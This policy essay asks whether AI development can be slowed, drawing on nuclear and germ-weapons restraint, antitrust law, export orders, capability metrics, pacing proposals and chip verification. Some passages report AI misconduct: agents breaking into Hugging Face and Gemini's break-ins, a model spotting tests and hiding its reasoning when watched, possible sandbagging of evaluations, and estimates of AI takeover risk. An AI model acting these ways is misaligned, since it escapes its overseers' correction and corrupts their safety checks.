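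Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, already lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let competitors coordinate medical supplies. But the law is meant to help the country produce more for its defence, so using it for an agreement to produce less would invite a legal challenge.

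OpenAI's proposal runs into the same problem. Developers that agree on when each may build a stronger model are agreeing on output, even if they call the agreement a safety standard. An agreement on a common testing method would be much easier to defend in court. A company can therefore legally pause alone, which is the most expensive way to do it, but it risks prosecution and lawsuits if it arranges for rivals to share the cost. Governments that agreed to stop nuclear tests did not face this legal risk.

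### Lobbying and federal opposition

Companies that cannot safely make rules together can ask the government to make them, and Anthropic has done so. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent examiners would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. His November essay goes further by proposing rules on the pace of development, including a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor.

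Critics suspect a commercial motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, rejected the charge and judged the company's fears to be sincere. But a rule can protect its sponsor from competition even if the sponsor's fears are sincere.

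The proposal's thresholds are better evidence. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules would cover Anthropic and its biggest rivals but exempt a start-up until it grew. But established companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a newcomer that has just crossed the thresholds, and a limit on the pace of progress would tend to preserve the existing order.

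The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas politicians are debating AI rules in public. The UA.News article that reports his view also says that in October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and that one of the company's chief lobbyists then promised to revise it. This weakens his argument. The revisions concerned whether federal rules would override state laws. By November Amodei was saying that federal law should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas.

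Brockman, who signed OpenAI's November call for limits, was also a founding donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

The federal government has resisted restraints on AI. A Republican proposal in Trump's 2025 tax bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called it "too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Trump was also sceptical of the calls to slow down in September 2026. This may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill limiting training would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

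### The White House accord and public opinion

Trump's alternative to legislation was a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results.

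The accord is voluntary, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it adds no regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own examiner. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

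None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may train its models or how capable they may become, as long as its controls work. The accord does state that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that have already appointed auditors would find such a law easier to accept. The signatories also commit to regular meetings on safety standards, but these meetings are far from an agreement to slow down, and a presidential signature does not exempt them from antitrust law.

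The public favours more than the accord provides. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. A 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. Both polls predate the incidents of 2026. They also measured general preferences, and it is easier to support slowing AI in general than to support slowing it while China does not. But a legislator who voted for limits on AI would probably not be going against public opinion.

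### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government used its power over a private developer more forcefully than before. It issued an export control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. The suspension applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers that day, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Its other models stayed online.

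The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The company said officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that rival models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right.

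The suspension lasted weeks. The government also had OpenAI delay a release that summer. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) carried the Associated Press's judgement that the June order was the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

The Commerce Department issued the order, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). The department's main authority over exports is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, which helps explain why an export order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

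The government can use this power quickly, and companies have few ways to contest it because the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of agency action. But the power fits AI awkwardly. Export controls usually apply to physical goods such as chips, and The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* observes that this order went further by dictating how a company could launch and distribute software. Customers of Fable 5 sent the model questions over the internet and did not receive a copy of it. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009 and 2011 that selling remote computing services was not in itself an export, so a company willing to sue might have an argument.

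More importantly for slowing AI, the order did not restrict training. American staff could have kept improving both models and using them to build the next ones. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and their closest weapons counterpart is the secrecy around bomb designs. Such controls give a government no obvious way to tell a company to develop less at home.

| Instrument | What it can stop | What it leaves alone |
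|---|---|---|
| Ending federal purchases | Sales to federal agencies | All other sales, and training |
| Export control order | Foreign access to named models, and in practice all access | Training, and other models |
| White House accord | Nothing by force | Any conduct a company chooses to continue |
| Law on the lines Amodei proposes | Release, and training past set thresholds without adequate safeguards | Smaller developers and foreign ones |

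### Whether private ownership blocks national restraint

The June order shows that a government does not have to own a model to take it off the market. Anthropic complied within hours. It is hard to imagine a government destroying a weapons stockpile that quickly. The United States took until 1973 to destroy the germ weapons that Nixon renounced in 1969.

Compliance came quickly partly because the developers are few and easy to find. Apart from the chipmaker Nvidia, five companies signed the White House accord, all of them based in the United States and subject to its courts. Private companies also face pressures that governments with secret arsenals do not. Investors can demand disclosure of risks, and people who suffer harm can sue, whereas governments have wide immunity for their weapons programmes. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with a new safety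 law. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks lawsuits alone are not enough.

However, the order came after a political quarrel between Anthropic and the administration, and Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI regulation, warned against "impulse and political favoritism". Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to use a statutory process with published standards. When a government acts quickly without clear rules, companies that expect arbitrary orders have a reason to hide problems from officials. A government that owns a weapons programme depends less on its contractors' trust because it can send in its own people.

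A limit on training is up to Congress. In 2023 Joe Biden acted without Congress, using the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs. His order did not stop anyone from training, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI could change beyond recognition.

A law would take longer to pass than an executive order would to issue, but it would be harder to reverse. The American halt in nuclear testing began with a spending bill that George H. W. Bush signed despite objecting to its restrictions on testing. But Congress was withholding money from the government's own programme, and it has no comparable AI budget to cut. It would have to prohibit private conduct, and the companies could challenge the prohibition in court, perhaps on the ground that the First Amendment protects computer code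 as speech.

Private ownership therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, for a country to begin restraining AI development. A firm acting alone can slow down less than a country can. In 2026, even the two developers that spoke most about caution held back for only weeks at a time and kept releasing new models.

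## A weapon you have or lack, and an ability that grows by degrees

A government or firm that decides to hold back has to say where it will stop. Nuclear testing made that easy, because an explosion either happens or doesn't. When Gorbachev halted Soviet tests, it was clear that a single blast would end the moratorium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also used explosions to classify countries, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

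A state can work towards a bomb gradually by enriching uranium in stages, but in the end it either has a device that will explode or it doesn't. When South Africa dismantled all six of its bombs, other governments could recognise what it had given up.

The nuclear powers also tried a limit partway along a scale, and it caused more trouble. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons underground. Seismologists could only estimate the size of a blast from its tremors, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that armies could settle on "no gas" without negotiating because the rule is simple, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. Limits on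 frontier AI nearly always raise similar questions.

### Two ways of measuring AI ability

METR gives AI models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and a model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

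Nothing in that series marks a place to stop. A government could have set a limit at one hour or one working day, but it would have struggled to explain why. The 50% success rate is also a choice, and every horizon is shorter at 80%.

The measure has also reached its upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model can do most of the longest tasks in a test, the test can't distinguish it from a much stronger one. No one could enforce a legal limit of 40 hours without a new test.

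OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models on a different scale, perplexity, and published OpenAI's own scores. The company tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert into the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI noticed at each level. The percentages are converted from its figures.

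| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown; OpenAI expects new abilities here |

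The scores change smoothly, but the models' abilities do not. Pachocki stressed that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He does not know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it. A regulator who had set a limit at 0.80 a few years ago would have been guessing which abilities would appear at that score.

Perplexity scores probably have a limit too, a lower one, because some of any text is unpredictable, though nobody knows how much. Near that limit, scores would barely move, even if small gains brought large jumps in ability.

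### Why restraint is harder without a line

A threshold on a smooth scale is partly arbitrary. Its defenders have to explain why a model just below it is acceptable and one just above it is not, and every developer close to the limit has a reason to argue for a slightly higher one. A moratorium on weapons tests sets the limit at zero, so allowing even one test would mean giving up the moratorium.

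Each step also looks harmless on its own. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that time horizons double about every four months. At that rate, they grow by roughly 19% in a month, which is hard to call an emergency, but eightfold in a year. A horizon of 16 hours would become 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height.

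The third difficulty is that there may be no single event that shows everyone the danger in time. Hiroshima did this for nuclear weapons, with terrible loss of life, before governments began to restrain them. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a much milder warning, and no legal limit on anyone's training followed. Restraint is possible without a disaster, as when Nixon gave up germ weapons, but his advisers agreed on what the weapons were and that they were of little use.

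### Proposed substitutes for a line

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and favours slowing it, responded in August with *How to pace the US frontier*, which presents four tentative options for the United States. Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's tiers followed in November.

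| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, option 1 | All improvement of frontier models, for a time | Government or outside auditors |
| AI Futures, option 2 | Compute for research: at least 70% must serve outside customers and 25% must go to published safety work | Auditors with wide access inside each company |
| AI Futures, option 3 | AI used in AI research: only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors who review how staff use models |
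| AI Futures, option 4 | Estimated risk, for example 1% per company per month | Several independent risk assessors |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of much stronger new models to improve later ones, for 60 to 90 days at first | A qualified government agency |
| OpenAI's tiers | How far AI may exceed human abilities, one level at a time | Not specified |

The first option is a stopgap. The government could tell companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers, leaving none for training. This would be fairly easy to enforce, but companies could still generate training data to use after the pause, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

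Option 2 leaves 5% of compute for improving models. The main difficulty is telling safety research from research that makes models stronger, since much work does both. AI Futures Project would avoid that judgement by making companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that passed off ordinary research as safety work would be funding research that its competitors could use. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a 5% safety minimum and raise it to 25% once the rules worked.

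A company could also get around the 70% rule by paying an outside customer to produce training data and send it back, or by training on its customers' conversations. The group would ban both practices and rely on auditors, whistleblowers and heavy penalties to enforce the ban. It would adjust the percentages using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. To get looser limits, a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests, although the group thinks auditors could catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks.

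Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, later reduced the idea to two parts: audited disclosure of how companies divide their compute, and a cap that holds research on stronger models to 15% of the total. In their example, a company starts with 64% going to such research. They roughly estimate that the cap, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year. Because that estimate comes from the group's own forecasting, it is better evidence of how the effects of different limits compare than of the length of the delay.

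Option 4 comes closest to limiting what people fear. The assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work in a given period leads to AI permanently taking control from people, and the government would set a maximum. The group's example is 1% per company per month. Three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together create about a 42% chance of disaster, close to the 40% that the group considers achievable while staying ahead of China. Over 30 months, the total would reach about 60%. A monthly limit would therefore have to fall as development slowed, or the extra time would add risk.

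The limit in option 4 is only as good as the estimates behind it. The group expects companies to press the assessors to find their models safe, and notes that a hostile government could use subjective ratings to punish a company it disliked. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, on the same group's blog, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so assessors would be approving models on unprincipled judgement. He also compares waiting for a danger threshold to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

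This objection is also relevant to Amodei's wider plan. According to UA.News, he would rather have an agency block models that cross certain capability thresholds without adequate safety measures than cap the compute companies spend on research.

### Waiting periods and tiers

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company that developed a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models stronger. An agency could lengthen the wait, and UA.News reports that safety work would have narrow exceptions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

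The word "significantly" brings back the problem of degrees, because a company could train a series of models, each only a little better than the last, and argue that none of them triggers the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the rule's effect on the generous assumption that it covers every small improvement. His median estimate is that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. He puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

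The 14-day rule is also hard to check. It exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so METR might be able to watch for violations, but someone would still have to decide whether each research task counts as safety work.

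OpenAI's tiers come closest to a series of thresholds, each with safeguards to prove before moving to the next. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that one condition for passing the first limit might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

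If perplexity defined the tiers, a company could stay within one while its models improved greatly, because perplexity reflects only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Mowshowitz still wants every developer to publish its scores, because the trend within one company's models is informative even when different companies' scores are hard to compare.

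### A nine-month delay, worked through

Option 3 can be tested with simple numbers. Suppose a firm finishes a better model every three months and, with the newest one, does research twice as fast as it did a year ago, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic. A month of progress here means a month of work at last year's pace, so three months at double speed give six months of progress. Suppose also that models three, six and nine months old let the firm work at 1.75, 1.5 and 1.25 times last year's speed, and that every further 12 months of progress adds 1 to the multiple for the newest model.

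Without a rule, the firm makes six months of progress in the first quarter. Its speed then rises to 2.5, so it makes 7.5 months of progress in the second quarter, and the gains keep compounding. Under the nine-month rule, its researchers must go back to the model from nine months ago and make 3.75 months of progress in the first quarter. They cannot use today's model until the fourth quarter.

| | Progress without the rule | Progress with the rule | Delay caused by the rule |
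|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 35 months | 20 months | About 4 months |
| After two years | 119 months | 55 months | About 8 months |

The delay is how much later the firm reaches a given point because of the rule. It grows because the rule slows the compounding. If newer models added no further speed, the delay would stay at just over two months. The example probably overstates the compounding, since researchers also need compute for experiments, and faster coding does not supply it.

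This pattern could win the rule some unlikely supporters. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should expect the rule to be a small burden, while people who fear a runaway acceleration should expect it to constrain companies just when that is needed. AI Futures Project makes this argument, and adds that the public would get to use each model before the company could use it to build the next one.

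Enforcing the rule would be harder than calculating its effect. If an engineer asked the newest model to fix a bug in training code, an auditor would have to recognise this as AI research. The group thinks auditors could learn this with practice. A firm might also keep improving an old model and claim its original date, unless the rule reset that date after any further training.

### Restraint by degrees

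One advantage of AI ability growing by degrees, with no clear threshold, is that a country can choose how much to hold back. The superpowers cut their arsenals gradually, but a state with one bomb left is still a nuclear power. A government wary of slowing AI could start with a 5% safety minimum or a two-week wait and see what happens.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to expect partial limits to have partial effects. In its model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. If horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years, and at half that rate they would grow eightfold. The result assumes that better methods come from experiments that use compute, which the paper calls contestable. If AI could improve itself through software alone, slower compute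 growth would hold it back much less.

Adjustable limits also make sense when the right time to slow down is uncertain. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to pause and then restart in a worse position. He describes pacing as choosing a speed, going faster when security is good and slower when institutions cannot keep up. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that nobody can time a pause to the most dangerous period, and that stopping too early prevents people from learning when that period will come. The post recommends caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes that can go up and down.

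The same flexibility makes such limits easy to weaken. A government could raise its country's research cap from 15% to 25% and call the change a technical adjustment, probably without making the worldwide headlines that resuming nuclear testing would.

### Whether self-building AI would supply a threshold

One future development looks more like a nuclear test. If an AI system built a better successor without human help, and that successor did the same, they would be doing something no earlier system had done. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and considers it too dangerous for any company to attempt. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point and might never, but could get there sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

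But companies are also approaching that point gradually. Amodei describes a spectrum that starts with AI models writing code to filter data, which they have done for years. Anthropic said its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Before full autonomy, human involvement may shrink to one person approving plans that nobody fully understands, and a company could still truthfully say that a human was in charge.

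UA.News reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they withdrew a control rod in steps and measured the neutrons after each one, which let them predict the rod position at which the chain reaction would begin to sustain itself. AI researchers have no theory that would let them make a similar prediction, and even the cause of past acceleration is uncertain. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, and Free Press Journal reports that the company credits this mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly to automation. Pachocki thinks AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

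The tests may also fail. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that evaluators were testing it, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. A model that behaves differently under test could hide growth in its ability to do research by itself from the monitoring on which OpenAI would base its first tier.

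AI Futures Project would set the trigger before full autonomy, at the point where a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Companies are unlikely to face that choice openly, so outsiders would have to infer what one would choose. The group warns that AI may pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that it has reached this one, so it wants to pilot moderate limits immediately. Some members think starting aggressive pacing now would clearly be good, while others see little or no benefit.

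## What outsiders can see of a weapons programme and of AI development

A country that limits its own AI developers has promised nothing to anyone, so foreign inspectors have no right to check that it keeps to the limit. What outsiders can see still matters, because a rival can respond to restraint only if it knows about it, and the country holding back needs to know whether the rival is catching up. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats his answer as a case of the assurance dilemma, the difficulty of knowing whether a rival will do what it says.

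Poor information about a rival tends to encourage racing. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and intelligence estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet launchers within a few years. Satellite photographs then showed how few there were, and in September 1961 the official estimate fell to between 10 and 25. By then the Kennedy administration had sped up its own missile programmes.

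### Tests, factories and bombs

Nuclear tests are the easiest weapons activity to notice from abroad. In September 1949 an American weather aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, and Truman announced the test before the Soviet government did. Underground tests release little dust, but they shake the ground. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how the organisation preparing for a worldwide test ban combines readings of tremors, sound in air and water, and radioactivity, and uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes.

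Gorbachev's moratorium was therefore easy to confirm. In July 1986 American scientists working with an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site with his government's permission. The United States could see the halt and could have matched it, but it went on testing.

Making the material for a bomb is less conspicuous than testing one, but enrichment and reprocessing plants are large or give off detectable traces. Assembling the weapon is much harder to spot, because a small laboratory is enough. In 1977 Soviet satellites photographed a South African test site in the Kalahari desert, and South Africa abandoned the test under foreign pressure. But it went on to build six bombs, and other governments could only guess at the number until de Klerk disclosed it. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991,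 partly because they were checking the sites Iraq had declared.

Inspectors can settle a dispute over a weapon by measurement if the weapon gives off a physical signal. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. They note that no comparable measurement can yet show whether an AI model is dangerous.

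### The Soviet germ weapons programme after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and has never had inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed, and over the next two years it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially belonged to the civilian drug industry. The network made medicines, but it also developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. Together with the military's laboratories, it eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

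In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Much firmer evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described it. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

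The Soviet Union could hide its germ weapons programme for so long because making vaccines and making germ weapons require much of the same equipment. A fermentation plant looks the same in a satellite photograph whatever grows inside it.

American restraint was just as hard to see. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. He changed his mind in December 1991, 22 years after Nixon's announcement, when he visited the former American weapons sites and found them out of use. An earlier visit would have taken one argument away from the Soviet programme's powerful backers, though it might not have stopped the programme.

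As far as anyone knows, the hidden programme did little harm to American security, because the United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that slowed AI might have no other capability to rely on if a rival secretly pulled ahead.

### What shows from outside an AI company

Large data centres are easy to find. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI processor, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They stress that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

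An H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, 10,000 of them need about a month to reach 10^25 calculations, the training threshold in Anthropic's proposed law. A site with 1,000 chips would need more than nine months. A data centre that could train such a model quickly is therefore big enough to see from orbit, and frontier developers now use sites many times larger.

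Chip purchases also leave records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it could identify the buildings for only 15% of them. Of the 4.5 million it could not trace to a major owner, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. Some buyers disclose their plans, as Anthropic did in its filing for investors. Anyone can test a model once a company has released it.

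Outsiders can see little of what happens between a company buying chips and releasing a model. A better training method may amount to a few pages of code, which a researcher can write without any visible sign outside the building. A company can also use a finished model internally for months before it tells anyone. The public learned of Gemini's break-ins only when Google disclosed them, about four months later. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, outsiders had little evidence beyond Amodei's statement.

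Outsiders also cannot easily tell what a computation is for. The same chips train models, run experiments and answer customers' questions, and a data centre's total electricity use does not reliably show which of these it is doing. In this respect a data centre is more like the Soviet vaccine plants than a nuclear test site, because outsiders can see the building but cannot easily tell its purpose.

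### Vaynman and Volpe on detection and secrecy

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, offers a general explanation of why states can limit some technologies and not others. It rates each technology on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version into a weapon. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on how many tasks it suits and how cheap it is to adopt.

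When military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, states need closer inspection to detect violations. When the technology is widely used, close inspection exposes more secrets, because an inspector who comes to look at one thing learns about many others. An agreement is hardest to reach when states need close inspection but it would expose too many secrets, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

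| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects. Long-range missiles from 1970 | Modest prospects. Warships, which states counted without inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects. Nuclear material, with intrusive inspections | Dead zone. Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons |

A study that applied the theory to 24 technologies found that some changed category over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for warheads and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet military had moved its missiles into hardened silos, while space rockets still stood on open pads. The United States could now tell them apart, so it stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

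Space technology moved the opposite way. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and during talks on anti-satellite weapons the Soviets wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled the dispute, but by then satellites served so many military and commercial purposes that the Americans feared what inspectors would learn. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

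Vaynman and Volpe predict the same result for AI. An inspector would need to see a system's inner workings to know its purpose, and governments would refuse because similar algorithms will run throughout their armed forces and industries. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what they build, and accept that other states could then respond only after the damage is done.

This prediction is less certain than the history behind it, because all 24 technologies are weapons or vehicles that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve weapons or form part of them, such as microprocessors, and much of AI falls in that category. A limit on training covers civilian and military models alike, so an inspector would only have to establish how much computing a training run used, although that could still reveal trade secrets.

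Their theory is also about agreements between states, so it does not rule out a country restraining itself. They put biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone, yet Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969 without asking anyone for inspections. The theory does help explain why the treaty that followed failed to stop the Soviet programme.

### Checking AI through chips and data centres

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI begin with chips, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, whose measures track new chips, find existing ones, or confirm that monitored chips do only permitted work. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first, because developers will need fewer chips to build a dangerous model as training methods improve, and smaller sites are harder to find.

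| Method | What it would prove | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and sales records | That a large site exists, and who owns most chips | In use |
| Inspectors and cameras on site | That declared chips are present and stay there | Could start at once, given access |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | Possible with existing technology, not yet used to check exports |
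| Sensors on the power supply | That a chip does only the declared kind of work | Laboratory tests |
| Network recording and recomputation | That the declared model produced the recorded answers | Small pilot |
| Limits built into chips | That a chip cannot exceed a set amount of training | Not ready |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simple method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates remote video inspection as relatively established. It also covers a timing method, in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

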